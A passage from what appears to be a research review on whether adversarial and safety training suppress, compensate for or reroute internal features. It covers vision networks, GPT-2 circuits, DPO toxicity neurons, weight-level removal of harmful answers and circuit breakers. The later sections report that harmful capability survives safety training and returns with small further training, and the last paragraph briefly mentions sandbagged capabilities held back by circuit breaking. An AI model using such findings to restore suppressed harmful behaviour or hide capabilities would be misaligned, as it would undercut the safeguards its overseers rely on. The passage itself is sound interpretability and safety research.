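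This broadening best fits a mild form of rerouting, in which additional features contribute to the decision and the old ones may contribute as much as before. It differs from the result in Elimadi's toy networks, where adversarial training dropped 70 features. It isn't suppression, and nothing suggests that a frequency changes function, as repurposing would require. It isn't quite compensation either, because an extra frequency raises the margin before there is any damage to cancel.

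The deletion test for rerouting could show whether the robust network still needs the ordinary network's frequencies. If it added correctly with those frequencies deleted, the decision would now depend on new features, whereas a failure would mean that the new frequencies only supplement the old ones. Robust training would have to start from a copy of the ordinary network, because networks trained from different seeds often learn different frequencies anyway.

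Measuring the response at only one frequency could be misleading. With a budget of 0.59, an attack on the one-frequency network moves f = 1 by the full 0.59. The best attack on the two-frequency network that aims for the answer 3 moves f = 1 by only 0.31 and uses the rest of the budget on f = 2. The two networks are equally sensitive at f = 1, but the response there is nearly halved in the second, which could be mistaken for suppression.

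### The same algorithm in more neurons

A broader computation need not occupy more neurons, and more neurons need not mean a new computation. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks without attention to add numbers modulo 31. They changed only the learning rule, by rescaling the gradients so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received a learning signal of the same size. To measure how many of the layer's 256 neurons the network used, they calculated

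effective neurons = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

where n is now the number of neurons and each a is the length of a neuron's outgoing weights. Equal lengths give the full 256, and a single non-zero length gives 1. Ordinary training gave about 154 effective neurons and the rescaled version about 254, with test accuracies of 99.8% and 97.6%. Both networks used the same Fourier algorithm.

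Sager and colleagues also report that the more widely spread networks survived the random deletion of more neurons. They call this robustness, but they did not attack the inputs. Their result matters here because it separates the size of a circuit (the part of a network that carries out a task) from the algorithm the circuit implements.

### Matched versions of GPT-2

Language models are harder to study because nobody knows their full algorithm. Elimadi (September 2026) compared ordinary and robust versions of GPT-2 Small, a transformer with 124 million parameters, in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. Both versions started from the same trained model and were then trained on the same billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order. The ordinary version learned only to predict the next token. For the robust version, half of the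 loss came from making that prediction under attack.

The attack used ten steps of PGD on the embeddings and could move each token's embedding by up to a tenth of the average embedding length. It raised the ordinary model's loss by 1.642 but the robust model's by only 0.362. The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to actual text, so the robust model is not necessarily protected against adversarial wording.

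The main task was indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Tom were at the station, and Tom gave the ticket to", the model should continue with "Anna". The ordinary model chose the right name on 99.6% of prompts and the robust one on 99.4%, so a difference in ability can't easily explain a difference in their circuits. On a second task, which asks for a year later than a given one, the robust model scored 0.442 against the ordinary model's 0.671. Elimadi therefore bases the main claim on the first task alone.

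The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstructed the robust model's activations slightly more accurately than the ordinary model's. Each SAE had 12,288 features and used 32 per token on average to reconstruct the activations entering the ninth of the model's twelve blocks. Over three seeds, the mean squared error was 1.1293 for the robust model and 1.1601 for the ordinary one, which is 2.65% lower, and the ranges did not overlap. The seeds varied only the training of the SAEs, so these results don't show how much two ordinary GPT-2 models would differ from each other.

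Reconstruction error depends on how a robust model was trained as well as on how robust it is. Of five other robust models, trained with weaker attacks or with less weight on them, two were almost equally robust, with loss increases of 0.494 and 0.495, but their reconstruction errors were 1.1432 and 1.1242. That gap is about 70% of the difference in reconstruction error between the ordinary model and the most robust one, measured the same way.

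The number of active features followed robustness more closely. On the name task, 1,612 SAE features were active at the relevant words in the ordinary model and 1,196 in the robust one. Separately trained dictionaries can divide the same activations more or less finely, and features that are inactive on these prompts may be active elsewhere, so the difference does not establish that the robust model dropped about 400 features.

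### Extracting a circuit

To find the circuits, Elimadi treated each model as a graph with 156 nodes (144 attention heads and 12 blocks of ordinary neurons, known as MLPs) and 32,491 edges that carry signals between parts of the model. Each prompt had a corrupted version with the two names swapped. Elimadi then used edge attribution patching, which applies the fast gradient estimate to edges, to score each one. The version used here takes the gradient at five points between the two prompts, so the scores depend less on the slope at any one point.

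The next step keeps the k edges with the largest scores, ignoring their signs, and gives all the others their values from the corrupted prompt. If Y is the score of the correct name minus that of the wrong one, the faithfulness of the circuit is

F(k) = (Y(circuit) − Y(corrupted)) / (Y(clean) − Y(corrupted))

Suppose Y is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A circuit that gives 2.4 has recovered 5.4 of the 6 points, so F is 0.9. The size of a model's circuit is the smallest k tested at which F reaches a chosen threshold. For the main pair of models, the values were:

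| Edges kept | Faithfulness, ordinary model | Faithfulness, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At a faithfulness threshold of 70%, the ordinary model's circuit has 512 edges and the robust model's has 1,000. At 80% and 85%, both have 1,000. At 90%, the ordinary model's circuit grows to 4,000 edges while the robust model's stays at 1,000, and at 95% they have 16,000 and 2,000. Elimadi regards anything below 85% as too unfaithful to count as a circuit, and concludes that robust training makes circuits smaller only when the faithfulness threshold is high.

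The direction of the result looks fairly solid. All four robust models that passed a check for gradient masking needed fewer edges than the ordinary model at 90% and 95%. A robust model trained on different text also needed fewer edges than its ordinary partner at both levels. At 70%, the order was less consistent, and the robust model in that pair had the smaller circuit.

The size of the advantage is much less certain. The ordinary model's faithfulness is 0.89 with 2,000 edges, so lowering the 90% threshold to 89% would cut the ratio from four to about two. The robust model's faithfulness also falls from 0.97 to 0.92 when its circuit grows from 2,000 edges to 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as more edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges, and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold. Elimadi extracted each circuit once, from the same 200 prompts,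 and did not measure how much the results would vary with other prompts or with another ordinary training run.

### Circuit size and rerouting

Even an exact count of edges would not show whether the robust model reaches its decision by a different path, because two circuits of 1,000 edges might share every edge or almost none. A larger circuit may contain new paths, or it may spread an old computation over more parts, as in the networks of Sager and colleagues. A smaller circuit may be a new shortcut or the old circuit without some of its minor branches.

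The threshold matters because each range of the curve reflects a different part of the computation. Recovering up to about 85% of the behaviour takes roughly the same number of edges in both models. The large gap appears in the last 10 or 15%, which seems to be spread over thousands of weak connections in the ordinary model. Perhaps robust training reduced many of these small contributions and left the main path alone. That would be closer to suppression than to rerouting, and the reduced contributions would resemble the small traces that Allen-Zhu and Li's feature purification removes. But the main path may also have changed while staying the same size.

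A direct test would compare the edges in the ordinary and robust models' circuits, which is feasible because both models began as the same network. Two random sets of 1,000 edges would share only about 31. Further training might move some edges anyway, so the overlap would need to be compared with that between two ordinary models trained on different data orders. The ordinary model's edges should also be tested for faithfulness in the robust model, since Elimadi notes earlier evidence that a circuit can overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still fail to reproduce the behaviour.

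Backup paths complicate the comparison further. Elimadi searched for them with conditional co-ablation, but the resulting circuits had only 10 to 14 components and were far below 85% faithful, so they can't explain the gap at 90% or 95%. The extraction also used only clean prompts and prompts with swapped names, so it shows how the robust model does an ordinary task but not which paths produce its decision when an attacker perturbs the embeddings.

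### Blur and noise are not attacks

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, measured responses to image corruption rather than adversarial attacks, before and after training. They fine-tuned copies of a vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with blur or random noise added. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. It made little or no difference on noisy images, and training on noise did not help with blur.

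To see how the decision develops, Gao and colleagues applied the network's final classifier to the output of each earlier layer. In the fine-tuned network, the correct class emerged at an earlier layer and had a higher probability in the middle to late layers than in the original network. They also trained SAEs on the second-to-last layer of each network and compared the feature activations for clean and blurred versions of the same image. The cosine similarities between these activations had nearly identical distributions in the two networks, so blur seemed to disturb the features about as much after fine-tuning as before.

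The response stays the same while accuracy improves, which appears to argue against simple suppression. But Gao and colleagues plot similarities for image patches, whereas the classifier uses a separate summary vector called the CLS token. Training could have made that vector less sensitive to blur without changing the patches much. Cosine similarity also averages over all the features, so it can miss a change in a few that matter for the decision.

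The title calls this adversarial fine-tuning, but it used blur and random noise, which, unlike an attack, are not tailored to the network's weights. Stevinson and colleagues illustrate the difference with ImageNet photographs selected because a vision transformer classified them correctly before a PGD attack and incorrectly after it. Its accuracy on the attacked versions was therefore 0%, but it was still 98% when random noise was added instead. Even if a network fine-tuned on blur keeps its old response to blur, that does not show how an adversarially trained network responds to an attack.

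## Do robust and standard networks compute with the same features?

The blur and noise experiments do not show whether a robust network still relies on the features of a standard one. Exchanging parts of the two networks tests this more directly. If the later layers of a robust network can work with the output of a standard network's early layers, the two may well share features, and robust training is unlikely to have suppressed most of them.

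### Joining half of one network to half of another

Model stitching builds a single network from two trained ones:

1. Take two networks of the same architecture and freeze their weights.
2. Run an image through the first few layers of one of them, the front network.
3. Pass the resulting activations through a small new connecting layer.
4. Feed its output into the remaining layers of the other, the end network, which produce the answer.
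5. Train only the connecting layer, then test the stitched network on new images.

In a convolutional network, the connecting layer computes

a′ = Ma + b

where a lists the activations of all channels at one position in the image, and M and b are the same at every position. In the early blocks of a ResNet-18, which have 64 channels, M and b contain 4,160 numbers in all, while the whole network has about 11 million. The layer can rescale and mix channels, which it has to do because separately trained networks don't share coordinates, but it can't compute much by itself.

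Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched ordinary and robust ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, joining them after each of the eight blocks in turn. They first trained the connecting layer on clean images. The attack budget was 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.67% | 0% |
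| Robust | 84.59% | 56.66% |
| Ordinary front, robust end | Between the two originals at every join | Lost once more than the first few layers are ordinary |
| Robust front, ordinary end | Between the two originals at every join | Kept only when the join is near the output |

On clean images, robust and standard networks could use each other's activations at any depth. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the two kinds of network are functionally similar in clean accuracy but generally not in robust accuracy.

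Training the connecting layer on attacked images made little difference. When the front layers came from an ordinary network, some robustness survived if the join was within the first few layers. When the join was in the middle of the network or later, a connecting layer trained only on attacked images put most inputs into a single class. Adding clean images to the training restored clean accuracy but not robustness. The middle layers of an ordinary network therefore seem to contain no robust features that a linear map can recover, although the first few layers do.

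The last layers were easy to exchange, probably because activations there have already formed a separate cluster for each class. Balogh and Jelasity tested this explanation by replacing the last layers of a CIFAR-10 network with those of a network trained to read house numbers, a task that also has ten classes. The stitched network still classified CIFAR-10 images well. Compatibility near the output is therefore poor evidence that two networks share features.

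When an ordinary end was attached to the robust front, robustness did not fall, even though the new last layers would probably have used any fragile features that reached them. As in Shafahi and colleagues' retraining experiment, this suggests that the earlier layers had already suppressed those features. Balogh and Jelasity used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, both based on gradients. This made little difference for the original robust network (56.66% with two attacks, 55.54% with all four), but gradient masking might be stronger in a stitched network.

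### High scores from unnatural activations

The clean-accuracy result depends on the assumption that a stitched network works only if the connecting layer translates one network's features into the other's. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) give a reason to doubt this in *Model Stitching*. They stitched every ordered pair of 16 small ResNets at all combinations of layers, and found that the output of a late layer in one network could be passed into almost any earlier layer of another with high accuracy. Either the late layers had kept nearly all the detail in the image, or the connecting layer was producing unnatural activations that happened to give the right answers. They measured how unnatural the activations were, but the results did not show which explanation was correct.

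In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found strong evidence that stitching produces unnatural activations. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, and stitched the layers of each network to one another. Any sensible similarity measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself, but stitching trained on the labels did so for only 63.75% of layers in the ResNets and 24.17% in the transformers. They also trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those that real images produce. In most cases, the detector separated stitched activations from natural ones almost completely, even though the stitched networks' accuracy was mostly excellent.

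Direct matching is an alternative that ignores the labels and chooses M and b to bring the connecting layer's output as close as possible to the end network's own activations for the same image. By this measure, every layer was most similar to itself, and when similarity was high, the activations looked natural.

Stitching can succeed even when the two networks have almost nothing in common. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu stitched networks trained on other tasks and other types of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. Clustering makes this possible. If a front network's activations for cats lie near one point and those for dogs near another, the connecting layer can map the two points to activations that the end network's remaining layers classify as "cat" and "dog", regardless of how the front network told the animals apart.

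### Testing what each network ignores

An experimenter can also test whether two networks use the same information by checking whether they ignore the same differences between images. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, build this check into the training of the connecting layer. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it over 200 steps until it produces nearly the same activations as the real image in the front network at the join. They then train the connecting layer on these synthetic images so that the stitched network reproduces what the end network does when given the same images directly, and test the stitched network on real images.

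Suppose the front network recognises dogs by their outline and the end network recognises them by their fur. A synthetic image might have the outline of a dog but no fur. The front network's activations are the same as for a real dog, but the end network, given the image directly, classifies it as something else. The connecting layer therefore learns to turn the activations for a dog into a wrong answer, and the stitched network fails on real dogs. If both networks used the outline, training would not cause this conflict.

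Athanasiadis and colleagues score the result by its agreement with the end network, not by accuracy:

agreement = (g · h) / max(g · g, h · h)

Here g and h are the class probabilities that the end network and the stitched network assign to an image. If g is (0.9, 0.1) and h is (0.5, 0.5), the agreement is about 0.61.

The method was validated on a network trained on CIFAR-10 images with added coloured pixels that indicated the class. This network did little better than chance on unaltered images. Ordinary stitching still measured high similarity between its deep layers and those of a normal network, while invariance-aware stitching measured similarity near chance.

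Using this method, Athanasiadis and colleagues found differences between robust and standard networks, even on clean images, that ordinary stitching had missed. They saw the same pattern in other architectures and on larger images. Pairs of robust networks agreed more than any other combination, including pairs of standard networks that differed only in their seeds. So standard networks also ignore different things from one another, and robust training doesn't explain the whole gap between a robust network and a standard one. Isolating its effect requires comparing that gap with the gap between two standard networks.

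Other comparisons suggest that robust training makes networks more alike in their invariances, the input changes they ignore. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports that adversarially trained networks shared more invariances, even across architectures, while pairs with one adversarially trained and one ordinarily trained network shared fewer. But *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) found only partial convergence. Representations grew more similar with robustness on ImageNet, but not consistently on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and more robust networks agreed less in their predictions on normal images.

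Two of Balogh and Jelasity's 2023 findings hold up despite these criticisms. They argue that label-trained stitching can still show a lack of similarity, so the failure to recover robustness from an ordinary network's middle layers is still evidence that the networks differ. The measured robustness of a network with a robust front and an ordinary end also holds, whether or not the two halves share features. The clean-accuracy result is not evidence of shared features, because it shows only that a linear map can make one network's activations useful to the other, which does not rule out wholesale suppression.

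### Fragile features as parts of robust ones

Robust and standard networks may respond to overlapping patterns, even if those patterns differ. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger robust patterns. For example, a robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog, while a non-robust one responds to the texture of its nose. A non-robust feature could instead respond to a dataset quirk unrelated to any robust pattern.

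Their test combines two methods from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a classifier on perturbed and relabelled images, where only non-robust features predict the label. They then tested it on images rebuilt with a robust network, where only that network's features should predict the label. They rebuilt each image by changing a randomly chosen photograph until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. If the non-robust features were unrelated quirks, the classifier should have scored at chance, 10%, on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images.

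It scored between 21% and 23% for robust networks trained at L2 budgets from 1/16 to 1. Springer and colleagues also used Ilyas and colleagues' control, in which the visible content consistently indicates a wrong class. If the two types of feature did not overlap, this classifier should have scored below chance. It scored 11–14%, and 22–25% on a nine-class version of ImageNet where chance is 11%.

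The CIFAR-10 effect is small, since an ordinary network scored 56–80% on the same rebuilt images. The control probably underestimates the overlap, because any robust features it learned would lower its score. The rebuilt images might also contain fragile patterns. But if a small texture is part of a larger pattern, rebuilding the larger pattern will tend to rebuild the texture too, so this objection is hard to separate from the hypothesis.

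If the hypothesis is right, suppression and repurposing become harder to tell apart. Suppose a dog pattern has 50 parts, and a feature's value is the sum of the parts it uses, where each part counts as 1, or −1 if an attacker has reversed it. An attacker who can reverse three parts can lower a feature that uses only the three parts of the nose from 3 to −3, but can lower one that uses all 50 only from 50 to 44. A robust network could drop the nose feature and compute the 50-part feature directly from the parts, which would be suppression. It could also keep the nose feature and use it, with a small weight, as an input to the 50-part feature, which would be repurposing. Springer and colleagues examined only images and answers, so their evidence is compatible with both.

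### Attacks from slightly robust networks

Networks that share features should also be open to the same attacks. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon attacked ResNet-50s that had been trained on ImageNet at different L2 budgets, and tested the resulting images on other, ordinary networks. Each attack aimed for a particular wrong class and could change colour values by up to 16/255. The table gives the share of images that the second network put in the attacker's chosen class:

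| Network receiving the attack | Source trained at budget 0 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, convolutional | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Such attacks might succeed by exploiting only a few especially vulnerable features, so Springer and colleagues also compared whole representations. They perturbed one photograph until the source network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a different photograph, then measured how similar the two images were in a second network's last hidden layer. For VGG16, the average cosine similarity was 0.333 with an ordinary source, 0.528 with a source trained at a budget of 0.1, and 0.333 with one trained at a budget of 5.

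Springer and colleagues conclude that slightly robust networks share features with every ordinary network they tested, while ordinary networks share fewer with one another. They suggest that very robust networks ignore many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use. If so, whether robust training suppresses features may depend on its strength, and a network trained against small perturbations may keep many features that training against larger ones would remove.

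The decline at large budgets seems better explained by fewer shared features than by weaker perturbations. A very robust network is harder to attack, so the perturbation may change its own representation less, and this alone would weaken the effect on other networks. But attacks on adversarially trained networks became more successful as the source network became more robust, which is hard to explain if the perturbations were too weak.

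### Do non-robust features come back?

To separate attacks on real features from attacks on one network's flaws, Crawford and colleagues average the class probabilities of four similarly trained networks and calculate

JSΔ = JS(clean image, attacked image) / average JS(clean images of the two classes)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The denominator compares pairs of clean images, one from the original class and one from the class the attack produced. A JSΔ of 1 means the attack changed the other networks' outputs as much as a real change of class would. If JSΔ is near 0, their outputs barely changed, and the attack probably exploited a flaw.

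A perturbation might also fail to affect the other networks because it alters a real feature that only one network learned. To check this, Crawford and colleagues designed perturbations to leave the other networks unaffected, relabelled the images with the attacker's class, and trained a new network on them. It scored 11.3% on the normal test set, close to chance, while a network trained on ordinary perturbations scored 62.0%. The perturbations therefore contained almost nothing useful about real images. They were also easily disrupted by random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, after which only 3.9% still produced the attacker's class, compared with 95.1% of ordinary ones.

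Adversarial training made features harder to manipulate, raising the average L2 perturbation needed to alter them from 0.38 in an ordinary network to 1.61 in a robust one. Crawford and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network so that small changes to its weights do little harm. At a budget of 1/255, this method raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and lowered the share of successful attacks with a JSΔ below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. The perturbation needed to alter features, however, stayed at 0.38. So a network can gain some robustness without its features becoming harder to alter, and this need not involve suppression or repurposing.

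Crawford and colleagues then returned to the network trained on images rebuilt to contain only robust features, and found that non-robust features had formed again. The network had low robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, and only 9.6% of successful attacks had a JSΔ below 0.10. Most of the attacks therefore altered features that other networks trained on the same images also used, rather than exploiting flaws in a network whose features were robust. When they used this network to rebuild images again, the results looked like the starting photographs, as they do with an ordinary network, whereas a robust network produces images that resemble the intended class.

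Crawford and colleagues explain this by entanglement. If robust patterns contain small predictive parts, images of those patterns do too, and nothing in ordinary training discourages a network from using them. In Elimadi's toy networks, by contrast, the 70 dropped features were independent of the others, so removing them left the rest intact. In natural images, filtering the training data does not seem to remove non-robust features reliably. A network may need continued adversarial training to avoid relying on them.

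This does not show that robust networks keep their non-robust features, because it was a new network that formed them again. Balogh and Jelasity (2023) provide more direct evidence. They cut a robust network in two, rejoined the halves with a connecting layer, and trained that layer on clean images. The layer could have passed the activations on unchanged, but at almost every position it raised clean accuracy above that of the original network. When placed in the first half of the network, it also removed much of the robustness. Because all the other weights were frozen, the layer could only rescale and mix activations that the robust network already produced.

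The early layers of robust networks must therefore still carry some fragile information, even though little of it seems to reach the last layers. But the experiment can't show how strong the early response was, because the connecting layer could have amplified a weak response tenfold or passed on a full-strength one. Measuring how far an attack moves the activations just before the join, relative to their normal variation, would distinguish a weakened response from one that later layers no longer use.

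## Language models: is unwanted content erased, damped or routed elsewhere?

When developers train a language model to stop writing insults or dangerous instructions, it is just as hard to tell a weakened response from an unused one. The best-documented dispute concerns toxic language. The models involved were not trained to resist attacks, so the dispute is about safety training in general. However, it is one of the few cases in which researchers have examined both the response (here, a neuron's activation on prompts that used to produce toxic text) and its effect.

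### Steering around toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a model with 24 layers. Each neuron in its MLP blocks has two weight vectors. The key vector k determines when the neuron activates, and the value vector v is what it adds to the residual stream x:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

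Here σ is the activation function. The activation mᵢ is the neuron's response, and vᵢ determines its direct effect.

To find toxic neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that separated toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They took the 128 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. The top-ranked vectors make swear words and insults more likely. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

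They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected:

loss = −log sigmoid(β [log(P(preferred)/P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected)/P₀(rejected))])

P is the probability that the model in training assigns to a continuation, P₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it, and β is a constant. If training doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket rises from 0 to 1.39 and the loss falls. When the preferred continuations were non-toxic, DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208.

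Every weight vector, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, yet the toxic neurons became less active. Since their keys had barely changed, the residual stream reaching them must have changed. For example, if a neuron's key k is (1, 0), moving its input x from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1) cuts k · x from 2 to 0.5 without altering the neuron. Lee and colleagues call this shift in the residual stream an offset and trace it to tiny changes in many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons' value vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still contributed to it because the neurons were mostly inactive. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the sign of what it adds.

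When Lee and colleagues artificially strengthened the responses of just seven of the toxic neurons after DPO, toxicity returned to 0.458. DPO had therefore suppressed the neurons' responses without erasing their ability to cause toxic text. But the experiment doesn't show that this suppression was the main reason toxicity fell, and DPO might have reduced it mainly by some other means.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

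*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this in four models. Its co-authors include Andrew Lee, who led the first study. The test used activation patching, setting chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. If DPO reduces toxicity by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, patching those neurons should reproduce most of the reduction.

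It reproduced between 2.5% and 24%. Yang and colleagues therefore looked at all the MLP neurons. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is m(v · w), where w is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. DPO can reduce this contribution by lowering the activation of a neuron that points towards toxicity, or by raising that of a neuron that points away from it. Some of these activations are negative to begin with. If v · w is −0.5 and the activation rises from −0.10 to −0.08, for instance, the contribution falls from 0.05 to 0.04. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose contribution had fallen into four groups, by the direction of v and the sign of the original activation, and patched one group after another. Their toxicity scores give the following shares of DPO's total reduction:

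| Neurons patched | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most toxic neurons | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Group 1: toxic direction, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Group 1 plus anti-toxic, negative | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Those two plus toxic, negative | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| All four groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The shares are not simply additive. In Mistral, patching 256 neurons had a larger effect than patching the roughly 71,000 in the first group, so each later group's contribution probably also depends on the order of patching.

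The last row also does little to isolate a mechanism, because the four groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is 52–58% of the neurons in each model. The contributions of the rest rose. Patching only the four groups therefore keeps the changes that reduced toxicity and discards those that increased it, which probably explains how it can reduce toxicity more than DPO does. The result still shows that DPO's effect is made up of very small changes across many neurons.

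A second experiment is more informative because it uses no activations from the DPO model. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. Llama's toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.241, the same as with DPO, and the other three models did slightly better than with DPO. The models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals somewhat less well. Tiny changes across the network are therefore enough to reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, though DPO may not work in exactly this way.

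Both studies found that the toxic value vectors survive. The second overturns only the claim that less active toxic neurons account for most of the improvement. Each neuron's direct effect stays almost the same, but the responses change. Toxic neurons become a little less active (suppression), and anti-toxic neurons become a little more active (compensation). Someone who measured only the total along w would see a smaller toxic signal and attribute all of the reduction to suppression. Sorting neurons into toxic and anti-toxic also depends on using a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three toxicity directions in GPT-2 Medium, most neurons pointed towards toxicity on some and away from it on others.

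### Other training methods and other harms

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six preference-training methods on three small models, using general preference data that did not focus on toxicity. In Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, DPO rotated features that the original and trained models shared. ORPO weakened the features related to preferences, while PPO and SimPO largely preserved them.

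Weaker features suggest suppression. Rotation is harder to classify, because later layers might respond to the new direction just as they did to the old one, and Sinha and colleagues did not intervene on the features to test this. The ORPO result may also reflect general damage, since ORPO cut Llama's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12. The description of the sparse autoencoders is also inconsistent, since they are said to have 4,096 features but the reported results concern features numbered 6,910 and 15,132.

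Complying with a dangerous request is a different behaviour from swearing, and the evidence on it looks different. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the individual weights on which this behaviour depends. They scored each weight W by

score = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the model's loss on a harmful answer. This is a first-order estimate of the weight's importance, and a negative score means that deleting the weight should make the harmful answer less likely. They deleted the weights that most supported harmful answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

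Deleting 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers and left most other abilities largely intact. However, the models became more cautious, and their ability to follow instructions declined most. Weights found using one type of harm, such as malware, also contributed to unrelated types, such as hate speech. The same procedure could not remove factual knowledge as cleanly.

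This separation seems to come from safety training. In models with only the initial training on text, harmful answers could not be reduced as easily. The separation grew gradually across checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, especially after preference training. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of extra training in general. But Mistral 7B Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, did not show the separation once they had disabled refusal.

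The models retained their knowledge of harmful content after the weights were deleted. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, and a little further training largely restored their ability to produce harmful answers.

Yang and colleagues found that training spreads its changes over all the neurons, and Orgad and colleagues found that a behaviour depends on only a few weights afterwards. Both can be true, because many small changes could easily leave only a few strong paths to a harmful answer. If different weights now carry the behaviour, that is a form of rerouting. But Orgad and colleagues did not track the response of any feature, so suppression of the other paths would fit their results equally well.

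### Circuit breakers

Training meant to resist attack goes further, and some of it acts directly on the hidden layers, which ordinary adversarial training leaves unconstrained. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wrote the desired internal change into the loss. Their method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, using two sets of text. One set contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse, proper refusals. The two losses are

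L(harmful) = max(0, cos(h₀, h))

L(retain) = ‖h₀ − h‖₂

where h₀ and h are the activations of the original and trained models on the same text. Minimising the first loss turns the activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to their old direction, and minimising the second keeps all other activations where they were. The total is

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L(harmful) + α(t/2T) · L(retain)

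at step t of T, with α a constant. All the weight is on the first loss at the start, and the two are equal by the end.

Suppose the original activation for a harmful passage is (3, 4). If the trained model produces (0.3, 0.4), the cosine is still 1, so shrinking the activation does not lower the loss. If it produces (4, −3), the cosine and the loss are both 0. The activation is as long as before but has no component in the old direction. The loss does not determine the new direction.

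Zou and colleagues applied this to layers 10 and 20 of Llama 3 8B. Averaged over nine kinds of attack and a test without any attack, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while its score on the conversation benchmark fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. In Mistral 7B, the share fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. A version of Mistral adversarially trained on attack prompts still fulfilled 31.7% of harmful requests, and its conversation score dropped from 7.60 to 6.00.

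"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" compares activations in Llama with and without circuit breakers as it reads the opening of a harmful answer. At layer 5 the activations were much the same. From layer 10 onwards the cosine similarity changed sharply, before the model had written a word of its own. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because training directly pushed the cosine down. The lengths of the activations are better evidence, since no term in the loss for harmful text controls them, and they often grew dramatically. The trained model therefore still responds strongly to harmful text, but in a direction that its later layers apparently can't turn into a coherent harmful answer.

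Zou and colleagues call the method representation rerouting. In the terms used here, it is closer to suppressing a direction, because the response along the old direction disappears. They did not test whether other units now carry the same decision, or whether the old direction would still have its effect if it were restored. The content itself does not seem to be erased. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) found in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that a capability treated with circuit breaking was held back but remained intact in the model.

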